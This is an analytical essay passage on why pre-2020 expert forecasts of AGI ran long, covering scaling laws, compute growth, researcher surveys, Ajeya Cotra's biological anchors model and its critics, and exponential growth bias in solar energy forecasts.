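Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers kept building their own knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods that used more computation kept overtaking those systems. The essay started what Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson* called "a lively debate" over brute-force computation and human ingenuity, so many researchers must have at least heard the case for scaling by the time of the 2019 survey. But Sutton did not include a scaling curve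 or predict when AGI would arrive.

A month before the essay, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns). OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of internet text, yet it could summarise an article given the right prompt. Gwern wrote in his annual review, *2019 News*, that the theme of the year was scaling.

The last of these results came out in January 2020, just after the period of the long forecasts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, follows a power law in each of model size, amount of text and training compute. Some of these power laws held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details such as the network's depth and width mattered little. Larger models also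 learned more from each word, so most of any extra compute was best used to train a larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models such as GPT-3.

### One curve, two readings

For compute, the exponent was about −0.05. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by some number k for which:

k^(−0.05) = 1/2

so k = 2^20, or about a million. The table compares this with the exponents for data.

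| Exponent | What it describes | Effect of one doubling | Increase needed to halve the error or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Data, in much of the earlier theory | 29% lower | 4 times |
| −0.35 | Data, the steepest curve at Baidu | 22% lower | 7 times |
| −0.128 | Data, for translation at Baidu | 8% lower | 225 times |
| −0.07 | Data, the shallowest curve at Baidu | 5% lower | 20,000 times |
| −0.05 | Compute, for language models | 3% lower | 1,000,000 times |

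The last row could support optimism, since anyone could buy the improvement and it showed no sign of stopping, or pessimism, since halving a model's loss takes a million times more compute. A millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings, would take six years from 2020 at OpenAI's rate of tenfold a year, but about 35 years at the pace that held before 2010. The same curve could therefore support an AGI forecast for the 2020s or the 2050s, but only if AGI required halving the loss, and nobody knew whether it did.

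The Baidu group itself published the most striking pessimistic estimates. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) asked experts how accurate they would like deep learning to be in five areas, then used the 2017 curves to calculate what that would take. The targets were only 1.4 to 3.9 times better than the best existing results. Reaching them would take 33 times more data for speech recognition and 971 times more for a model that predicts text letter by letter. The models would have to be 6.6 to 456 times larger, and by simple estimates, training them on the systems then in use would take "decades to centuries".

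The 2019 paper urged chip designers to build hardware with more memory and predicted models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so it did not treat further scaling as impossible. The following year, OpenAI built GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The paper's estimated training times were so long partly because its calculation used recurrent language models, which read text one step at a time and are hard to spread over many chips. GPT-3 was a Transformer, which avoids this problem. A researcher who concluded from the paper that scaling would not lead to much soon would therefore have been relying on a calculation that was sound for recurrent networks but did not apply to Transformers.

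An accurate forecast of the loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Gwern explains this using the number of bits a model needs, on average, to predict the next character of English. An untrained model needs 8. A model that has learned how often each letter occurs needs about 5, and at about 2 its sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" might save less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guesses, but any reader would immediately notice the difference. By this argument, the small improvements at the end of the curve, which take a lot of compute, could be the ones that require reasoning.

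Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats, a larger unit. In nats, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by a quarter. With that modest improvement, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 mostly couldn't. Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted, with numbers, that this ability would appear at that point, and answered, "Not that I know of." He had expected the loss curves to start bending before models got that large, even though he was more sympathetic to scaling than almost anyone outside OpenAI.

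A forecaster before 2020 could have extrapolated the loss quite well, but predicting a date for AGI also required an assumption about how low the loss had to go or how much compute AGI would need. Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the compute requirement later in 2020.

### Too expensive to last

There was also a respectable argument that compute growth would stop when the money ran out. If spending could increase tenfold five or six times, it could sustain the pace OpenAI had measured for only five or six years.

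People who expected that trend to break were right. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which came out in October 2017, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) GPT-3 used 3,640 in 2020. At tenfold growth a year, compute would have increased roughly 400-fold over that period, but it only about doubled.

Scaling continued after growth slowed. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to train, which Gwern pointed out was expensive for a machine-learning project but cheap for a government or a large company. He estimated that $10 million to $100 million would pay for a model with trillions of parameters, even without efficiency gains. Many researchers, he says, thought spending that much was absurd. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which works out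 at a little over fourfold growth a year. The sceptics were right that the rate OpenAI had measured wouldn't last, but anyone who inferred that developers would soon have to stop scaling underestimated how much they would be willing to pay.

### Who expected AGI early?

The clearest early forecast came from Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reports that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, and gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg started from computing power, predicting that machines capable of 10^18 operations a second would be common by 2020. No supercomputer officially reached that speed until 2022. At the end of 2011, he left his forecast unchanged.

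Legg's 2008 thesis suggested measuring intelligence partly by how well a system fills in missing words, which is close to how language models are trained. In Patel's 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said that a very good predictor of sequences has "solved a lot of the problem already", and that adding search and a reward signal would produce a general agent. He still expected AGI around 2028. More recently, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported his estimate for minimal AGI, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects AI to cover the full range of human thought three to six years after that.

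Legg is an odd example to cite for the underreaction view, because he didn't react to the evidence either. He chose his dates in 2009, three years before AlexNet, and has hardly changed them since. His example shows that an informed person could defend a short timeline then, but not how much someone who started at 2060 should have updated on AlexNet or GPT-2. His 90% range was also narrow for an extrapolation of hardware. If he split the remaining 10% evenly, he gave AGI only about a 5% chance of arriving after 2036.

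OpenAI's early staff bet on scaling. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had also helped to build AlexNet, later said that the ideas had all existed but people had lacked data, compute and "conviction". In the summer of 2019 he said, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recalled that while training a program to play the video game Dota 2, the team kept expecting progress to stall, but it never seemed to. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, created a for-profit company to raise money for larger models. These statements and decisions show what OpenAI's leaders thought would work, but not when they expected AGI.

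In Gwern's view, DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, believed that AGI would need new algorithms for each part of the brain's work, and that each part could then scale. He guessed in 2020 that DeepMind's approach might take another decade or two. So even people who disagreed with OpenAI about scaling could reasonably expect AGI well before 2060.

Karnofsky's forecast of May 2016 is the best documented. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more, and defined the term as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He relied on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been working with three others to list the kinds of reasoning that AI still couldn't do. The list wasn't obviously long, several of the problems might have the same solution, and none clearly required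 decades of trial and error. A few more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

He also considered whether AI's history of false alarms should lower the estimate. He agreed that researchers tend to be too enthusiastic about their own field, but after reading Muehlhauser's history of the early predictions, he didn't think the past failures justified lowering the estimate by much. Someone might weigh the memory of the winters in this way without being biased by it.

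However, Karnofsky's estimate was not especially bold. In the survey that opened three days before he published it, respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within twenty years gave a median of 10%, and HLMI is mostly a harder target than transformative AI. His "at least" leaves room for a higher figure, but his stated estimate roughly matched the typical respondent's. He differed in acting on it by making the risks of advanced AI a major priority for his organisation. He said he might not have done so if the chance had been much lower.

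Much of this evidence involves Amodei. While working on Deep Speech 2, he saw the error fall as the data grew. He then advised Karnofsky, was the first author of OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute, and co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper. The early believers were therefore less independent of one another than they appear in a list of names. His case also suggests that people who took scaling seriously had often run the experiments themselves, which few survey respondents had done.

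### The 49 who answered twice

Most of the field did not shorten its forecasts. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the median forecast date for HLMI was 2058 in 2016 and 2060 in 2019. Their review of 19 surveys going back to 1972 found a similar drift toward later dates. Most of the surveys before 2016 produced dates between 2035 and 2050, while most of those since 2016 produced dates between 2040 and 2070.

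Among the 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Under the 2016 forecast, three years without HLMI would justify a delay of only a year or two. The rest of the fourteen-year shift would have to come from something the researchers had learned, or from noise.

With 49 people, the change may well be noise, and it isn't statistically significant. Answers to the two wordings of the question moved in opposite directions. Only 14% of the panel had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply the second time. That would make the panel's dates later in both years, but it can't explain why they moved.

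The panel does make a large move in the other direction unlikely, even though the power laws, the compute trend, GPT-2 and Sutton's essay all appeared between the two surveys.

These researchers may have had a good reason not to change their HLMI forecasts, since they had also seen the documented weaknesses of the same systems and could have given those equal weight. But the new sample's other forecasts make this harder to believe. Its respondents were more optimistic about AI writing a bestselling novel, assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top 40 song. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change for the novel. If so, researchers had noticed that language models were improving and adjusted their forecasts for writing, but not for HLMI.

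### Wrong or unlucky?

In *2019 News*, Gwern asked whether he and nearly everyone else had been wrong to ignore neural networks for so long, or just unlucky. He wrote that he was usually willing to believe a trend on a graph, but he couldn't remember a graph of neural networks' performance that he should have believed in the 1990s. If none existed, he wanted to know why.

He answers that the field was in a trap. A method that learns almost everything from data needs a lot of data and compute before it works well. While both are scarce, researchers get better results by building knowledge of the task into the program. The general method therefore does worse in every comparison, gets little funding and looks useless. Because its record is so poor, nobody tries it again when computing gets cheaper. The specialised methods may benefit least from faster machines, but nobody can see that until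 the machines arrive.

Gwern adds that researchers couldn't have solved this problem by thinking harder. A convincing demonstration on a supercomputer would have justified the expense, but finding the right techniques would have taken many failed runs on the same machine. Researchers had good ideas that they couldn't test properly. For example, he says someone published a version of residual networks, which make it possible to train very deep networks, in 1988, but it worked at a scale too small to be useful, and others reinvented it in 2015. Researchers got past the problem only when they could run the experiments and beat the competition with a single graphics card.

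The account of AlexNet's old-fashioned design fits this story, but supporters of a method that never worked could tell the same story, since they could always say that they needed a bigger computer. A forecaster in 1995 had no way to tell a method that needed more computing power from one that would never work, which supports Gwern's view that people who dismissed neural networks then were mostly unlucky.

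The trap is a weaker excuse for forecasters after 2012. By Gwern's own description, it had been broken by then, because neural networks were publicly winning contests on cheap hardware. A smaller version remained, because nobody could find out what a language model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would do without paying millions of dollars to train one. Until OpenAI did so, sceptics and believers were arguing without that evidence. This is a fairly good defence of the 2016 respondents, who also had no general scaling curve.

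Lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for the long forecasts of 2019. The graph that Gwern had wanted in the 1990s had appeared almost two years earlier, in a paper he now thinks should have been the most important of 2017. He gives two reasons why people missed it. First, it had no immediate use, so news about Transformers and game-playing programs drew more attention. Second, researchers overrated clever algorithms because papers present discoveries as products of insight and leave out the compute-intensive trial and error. In 2020 he was harsher, accusing eminent experts of warning that hype might bring on another AI winter while making no checkable predictions. But he quoted none of them, and the two reasons he gives now don't involve the winters.

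The graph gave a respondent in 2019 reason to forecast AGI somewhat earlier, though not as early as 2030. Gwern's forecast suggests how much earlier. He had put AGI well past 2050 until AlexNet, and says that his timeline then dropped by about two years every year, with a few periods when he thought he had gone too far. Over the three years between the surveys, that pace would have moved a date of 2062 to between 2056 and 2059, depending on whether he meant the date itself or the time remaining, but the 49 researchers moved to 2076.

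## The biological anchors report, a long forecast made by extrapolation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out her assumptions in full, whereas survey respondents never had to say what they assumed about the growth of compute. She accepted that scaling could lead to powerful AI and extrapolated compute decades ahead, so reluctance to extrapolate can't explain why her median was still about 2050.

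TAI stands for transformative AI, the term Karnofsky had used in 2016. Cotra defined it more exactly as software that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year, if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. The report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, but she wrote that the conclusions were her own and not the organisation's official view.

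### Compute required and compute affordable

The method treats compute as the main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. Cotra therefore asked how much compute training a transformative model would take with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

For the first question, her main formula multiplies three quantities:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of its experience. Cotra started from an estimate for the human brain and raised it tenfold, to 10^16, because 2020 designs seemed less sophisticated than the brain. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. She expected the model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

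H, the horizon length, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to judge whether the model did well. A next-word prediction can be scored at once, while judging how well a model runs a company might take years. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A year is about 30 million seconds, so going from a one-second to a one-year horizon multiplies the compute by more than ten million. Her median estimates ran from about 10^31 operations for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

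Cotra based three of her six "anchors" on short, medium and long horizons. She based the other three on the computation a brain does while a person grows up, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, most of it by nematode worms. She gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% of the total for the possibility that all six were much too low.

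The second question depends on how fast chips get cheaper and how fast spending grows. Each year, better algorithms also reduce the amount of compute required. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the requirement has fallen to what the richest developer can afford. Alexander's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

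Cotra's median was nine years earlier than the 2016 survey's, but her 10% date was six years later. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but it suggests that her detailed model gave a lower probability to early dates than the several hundred researchers surveyed did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, later said one reason was that Cotra had entered the rates of progress as single fixed values, without allowing for the chance that they were wrong.

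Cotra expected spending on a single training run to rise steeply, from perhaps $5 million for GPT-3 to $1 billion by 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest run of 2050 to cost only $300 million. Developers have already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on single runs, so Cotra's forecast for 2025 was somewhat too high and the superforecasters' forecasts were far too low.

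### Checking the growth rates

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that Cotra was right about nearly everything except how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as many operations and new methods make each operation twice as useful, effective compute grows fourfold.

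Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year and that it actually grew 10.7 times. The second figure matches his table, which uses Epoch AI's data, but the first doesn't. In the table, 3.6 is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast physical compute grew, before counting better algorithms. Cotra's own assumptions were growth of 1.4 times a year in spending, 1.3 in the compute a dollar buys and 1.3 in algorithmic efficiency:

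1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4

The difference in growth rates shifts the date of AGI by ten years. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and Alexander says AGI in the model takes twelve orders of magnitude more. The number of years needed to get there is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 3.6 times a year that is 22 years, which would put AGI in 2042. At 2.4 times a year it is 32 years, which would put it in 2052, Cotra's median.

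Using constant rates simplifies her model, so the exact match is partly luck. If spending had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would have increased only about fivefold by 2025, whereas a $1 billion run implied a 200-fold increase. But the arithmetic is good enough to show how much effect each error had.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cover twelve orders of magnitude | Date |
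|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, with algorithms halving the compute needed every 32 months | 2.4 times | 32 years | 2052 |
| The same, but halving every 16 months | 3.1 times | 25 years | 2045 |
| The same, but halving every 8 months | 5.1 times | 17 years | 2037 |
| The same, but algorithms improving threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates | 5.5 times | 16 years | 2036 |
| All of Epoch AI's rates | 10.7 times | 12 years | 2032 |

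Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200%. This difference accounts for a little over half of the error in the growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. Longer training runs, which she left out, account for about a quarter. The rest comes from spending and chip prices, where her estimates were close.

The table doesn't show that transformative AI will arrive in 2032. Growth at Epoch AI's pace would have covered about half of the twelve orders of magnitude by 2026, but the rest will be expensive, and nobody has shown that the estimate of the compute required is correct. Because of the faster start, though, the same calculation would give a date in the early 2040s even if growth fell back to Cotra's original pace at the end of 2026.

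Alexander cites as support John Crox's 2025 update of a model by Davidson, which built on Cotra's and allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Alexander says the model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But faster growth alone moved the model's date only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the compute required by nearly four orders of magnitude, based on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox called this cut debatable.

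### The starting point

Alexander also thinks the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave an average close to the most plausible one. He is right about the average, but a different, defensible set of weights could have moved the forecast date substantially. The seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's short and long horizons correspond to almost nineteen years at the pace she assumed.

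A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, identified another weakness. To estimate the compute needed with 2020 methods, Cotra had to judge how far those methods fell short of the brain. According to the comment, which Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, she put the gap at about two and a half orders of magnitude, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons provide little information about machine learning in 2020, because they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

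If algorithms improve by 30% a year, a starting point that is twenty years out of date changes the requirement by a factor of about 190. If they improve threefold a year, it changes the requirement by a factor of more than a billion. So the vague starting point was a tolerable weakness under Cotra's assumption about algorithms, but a serious one if Epoch AI is right. Alexander replied that she had also compared AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, which should have tied the estimate to its date somewhat better.

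### An honest error or a lean?

The parameter Cotra got most wrong was algorithmic progress, and she had said that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. In the same passage, which Alexander reprints, she wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with about 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved roughly every 16 months. She also had Christiano's summary of a 2013 study by Katja Grace, in which the halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

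She then adjusted the estimate towards slower progress. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like ImageNet, but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree about the size of the adjustment, and some to think it should go the other way.

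Those readers would have been right, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the savings. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Some evidence of this was available at the time. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also reported halving times of 25 days to six months on other, mostly harder tasks.

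Cotra's adjustment, which she made with little research, roughly doubled the halving time, from 16 months to about 32. If she had halved it instead, to 8 months, algorithms would have improved by a factor of 2.8 a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and her date in the table would have been 2037, about fifteen years earlier. This counts against Alexander's argument that her date would still have been far too late if she had adjusted the figure in the other direction.

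That doesn't make her judgement biased, because her reason was sensible and 32 months fell within the range from Grace's study. Alexander notes that her smaller errors also made her forecast later, but four independent errors would all fall on the same side by chance one time in eight. Her errors weren't independent, because the same boom paid for more researchers, more chips and longer runs.

### Yudkowsky's charge

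Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method in 2021. He thought nobody could know how much compute AGI would need, and that even a modest change within deep learning could upset the calculation if it cut the compute required by more than half every two years. He gave few dates of his own, but said that if he had to pick a direction for the error, Cotra's timeline was too long. He later cited reasoning models as an example of what he had meant. Alexander doubts that they explain much of the error, because they changed something Cotra's model didn't measure, and their effect was probably too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

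In 2025 Yudkowsky said Open Philanthropy's staff had told him that Cotra's report represented the views that would govern its funding. He asked whether anyone there with shorter timelines had held real power over the money before ChatGPT. He blamed Cotra less than the people who had chosen her for the job. In his view, an institution that wants to seem daring will still reward conclusions that don't shock it. As evidence, he cited an Open Philanthropy prize contest for essays that might change its mind about AI, and said all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk.

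People who had worked at or with Open Philanthropy disputed this. Several said that many staff had expected transformative AI within thirty years, and that most of the organisation's AI safety spending was aimed at futures in which AI came early. One who had worked on Davidson's model said that a version existed by December 2021, and that it was published two months after ChatGPT because revisions had taken a year. Others pointed out that the organisation's advisers had earned large returns by betting that AI would progress faster than the markets expected, and that the superforecasters had been much more conservative than Cotra.

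These replies weaken the claim that Open Philanthropy acted only on long timelines. They don't settle what influenced the report, because an organisation can prepare for early AI while publishing a later date as its best estimate. (Yudkowsky had said in advance that tolerating dissent wouldn't impress him.)

Karnofsky had offered another defence in 2021, when he called the report a tool for informing timelines, not a complete forecast, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, and argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it was valuable for setting limits. If 2052 was only a limit, AGI arriving earlier wouldn't refute the report. But that year Karnofsky also wrote that his own best guesses were similar to the report's, and that he preferred "to err on the conservative side when making estimates like this". One reader objected that, for someone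 preparing for a danger, the conservative assumption is that it comes early.

Karnofsky's remark is the most direct evidence in this dispute of a lean toward later dates. It shows that he, as head of Open Philanthropy, knowingly favoured caution and took caution to mean a later date. It doesn't show that Cotra made her adjustment for the same reason.

### Could the model have given a different answer?

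Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a milder version of the charge in a comment on Alexander's 2026 article. He suggested that the social climate may have more or less fixed the conclusion, and that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other figure until the date sounded reasonable again. He meant the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not deliberate deception.

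Alexander answered that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He said the AlexNet work was the only real study of its kind, so Cotra had little freedom to choose a different number.

Ngo replied by citing Cotra's later forecast. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040 after making about five changes to her reasoning, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed most of the shift to thinking and talking about the question, not to events, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020. Ngo found it suspicious that she had moved in the same direction as general opinion, but acknowledged that opinion shifted most after ChatGPT's release, and she had moved before it. He admitted that the social explanation was worryingly hard to disprove.

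Daniel Kokotajlo's experience shows how much freedom the model gave its users. He replaced the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people start with an intuition and then look for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that he had originally expected AGI around 2050, and that working with the model was one of the main things that changed his mind, though he accepted that intuition still played a central part.

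If Kokotajlo remembers correctly, the framework helped him a great deal, even though its published median was probably too late. It split the question into parts that he could check, which a survey answer of "forty years" does not do. Because of that split, people can now identify which of Cotra's assumptions were wrong.

### Pressure to sound moderate

Yudkowsky and Ngo describe a pressure on forecasters to avoid dates that sound extreme, because colleagues, employers and readers might not take such a report seriously. This pressure would exist even in a field with no history of failure, and neither of them blames memories of the AI winters for Cotra's date.

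Cotra was under pressure to forecast a later date, whether or not she gave in to it. One admirer of the report wrote in 2026 that if she had used the correct rate of algorithmic progress in 2020, he wouldn't have believed the figure and would have trusted the rest of the report less. A forecaster with readers like him has a reason to settle doubtful judgements in favour of the later date, perhaps without noticing. But many of those readers already found 2052 surprisingly early, so she hadn't simply told them what they wanted to hear.

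Some people had another reason to keep short timelines quiet. A participant in the 2025 dispute recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy wanted to take seriously the possibility that AI would arrive early, but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important enough to help build, but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and he said he couldn't describe the event in detail. If it is accurate, some public forecasts from before 2020 were longer because the people with the shortest timelines stayed silent.

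If conformity rather than memory of the winters kept forecasts long, newcomers and veterans should give similar dates, people should give earlier dates in private than in public, and everyone's forecasts should move earlier together once early dates become respectable. The 2016 survey found no clear effect of seniority, and forecast dates moved much earlier after ChatGPT. Both results fit conformity somewhat better than memory of the winters, though the shift after ChatGPT also fits an honest response to new evidence.

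We can't tell from Cotra's case how much conformity affected the surveys, because she wrote under her own name for an employer that funded work on the subject, whereas survey respondents answered alone. To find out, somebody would have had to ask the same researchers in 2016 for both the date they would give in a talk and the date they would bet on.

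## Do experts underpredict exponential technologies outside AI?

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained why predictions about technology are usually too cautious. People are "inclined to extrapolate into the future along a straight line", he wrote, but science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Muehlhauser found the remark while looking for early AI sceptics. If experts in other fields make the same mistake, it may explain the long AGI forecasts without any need to invoke the AI winters.

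Shannon added that people forecast from past trends and miss sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line doesn't solve this problem, because data on train speeds can't predict the invention of the aeroplane.

In the same article, though, he called machines smarter than people "a long way in the future" and expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for ten or twenty years. That long forecast was a good one. Anyone who had used his remark about exponential growth to argue for AGI by 1980 would have been badly wrong.

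### Misjudging a curve

People tend to project growth in a straight line, so they underestimate how far something will get if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria measured it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) by showing people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asking them to continue the series by intuition.

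Suppose a pollution index reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index will be:

148 × 2.7^5 ≈ 21,000

Someone who adds the latest rise of 93 every year gets only 613. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of their subjects to give less than a tenth of the correct answer, which here would mean less than 2,100. A person who answers 2,100 has noticed that growth is speeding up, but has treated the index as growing 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience of things that grow improved people's answers.

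Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied the same bias among American households in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). If a borrower repays a $1,000 loan in twelve monthly instalments of $100, the interest comes to $200, so the annual rate looks like 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households tended to underestimate rates like this, and those with the largest errors borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

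The participants in these experiments made their estimates in their heads. An engineer with a spreadsheet can plot a series on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, and extend the line. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about professional forecasts, but better evidence about survey answers given in a minute or two without a graph.

### Solar capacity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes yearly scenarios for how much solar power the world will install. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey discusses a well-known graph of these scenarios by his colleague Auke Hoekstra. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match actual installations, then assumed that annual additions would stay about the same. Constant additions make total capacity rise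 in a straight line, so this looks exactly like the mistake Shannon described.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2018 baseline scenario had annual solar additions falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that the world added more than 600 GW in 2025. The industry association SolarPower Europe puts the 2025 total at 664 GW in *Global Solar market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), while the International Renewable Energy Agency puts it at 511 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). Even the lowest count is more than five times the scenario's figure for 2035.

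Companies that sell forecasts did little better. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual solar installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Installations exceeded that range in 2020, despite the pandemic.

| Forecast or scenario | Made in | Solar capacity added | Outcome, by the IEA's count unless noted |
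|---|---|---|---|
| IEA baseline scenario | 2018 | 90 GW a year by 2035 | Over 600 GW in 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2019 | At most 125 GW a year through 2024 | About 135 GW in 2020 (PV Tech); about 540 GW in 2024 |
| IEA forecast | Start of 2024 | About 390 GW in 2024 | About 540 GW |
| IEA forecast | October 2025 | Nearly 600 GW in 2025 | Over 600 GW |
| IEA current-policies scenario | 2025 | About 540 GW a year to 2035 | Not yet known |

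The IEA defends the scenarios by saying that they describe what would happen if governments more or less kept their present policies, not what it expects to happen. The EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, similarly explains its own low figures by saying that Congress kept extending tax credits that the projections assumed would end. Wrongly assuming that a tax credit will end is a different mistake from underestimating how fast a technology will grow.

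Koomey doesn't think policy can account for the flat lines. He argues that if policy alone had driven the previous decade's growth, the same policies would not suddenly stop producing it. The cost of solar panels has also fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018, so even at a constant 100 GW a year, capacity would have grown fivefold in twenty years and costs would have fallen by 40 to 50%. Annual installations would be unlikely to stay flat as panels became that much cheaper.

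The defence also doesn't cover the IEA's forecast for 2024, which had a horizon of less than a year. Canary Media's *Solar power keeps beating expectations* (2024) reports that the forecast was 200 GW too low, based on an estimate of 593 GW for the year from the research group Ember. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives the IEA's own later count as about 540 GW, which makes the shortfall nearer 150 GW. Either way, a well-staffed agency missed a large part of a boom that was already under way.

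But solar growth is now slowing. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected annual installations to dip between 2026 and 2028. SolarPower Europe, a trade group with an incentive to be optimistic, forecasts an 8% fall in 2026, the first in over twenty years. It attributes this to a 24% drop in China after policy changes, which lends some late support to the IEA's view that policy matters a great deal.

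People who extrapolated exponential growth have also been wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, noted that a simple extrapolation of solar's growth had it supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 9% of electricity in 2025, so the IEA's figure will probably prove much too low. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's share of all energy was roughly 2%, a tenth of the extrapolated share with one year to go. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

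### Solar costs

Costs are a better test of expert judgement, because analysts have tracked them for decades and they depend less directly on what governments decide to build. Exponential growth bias can't explain underprediction here, since it works in the opposite direction for a falling quantity. If a cost drops from 100 to 90 in a year, a straight-line projection reaches zero by the tenth year, whereas a steady fall of 10% a year leaves the cost at about 35. Someone extrapolating in a straight line would therefore have expected solar power to become cheap sooner than it did.

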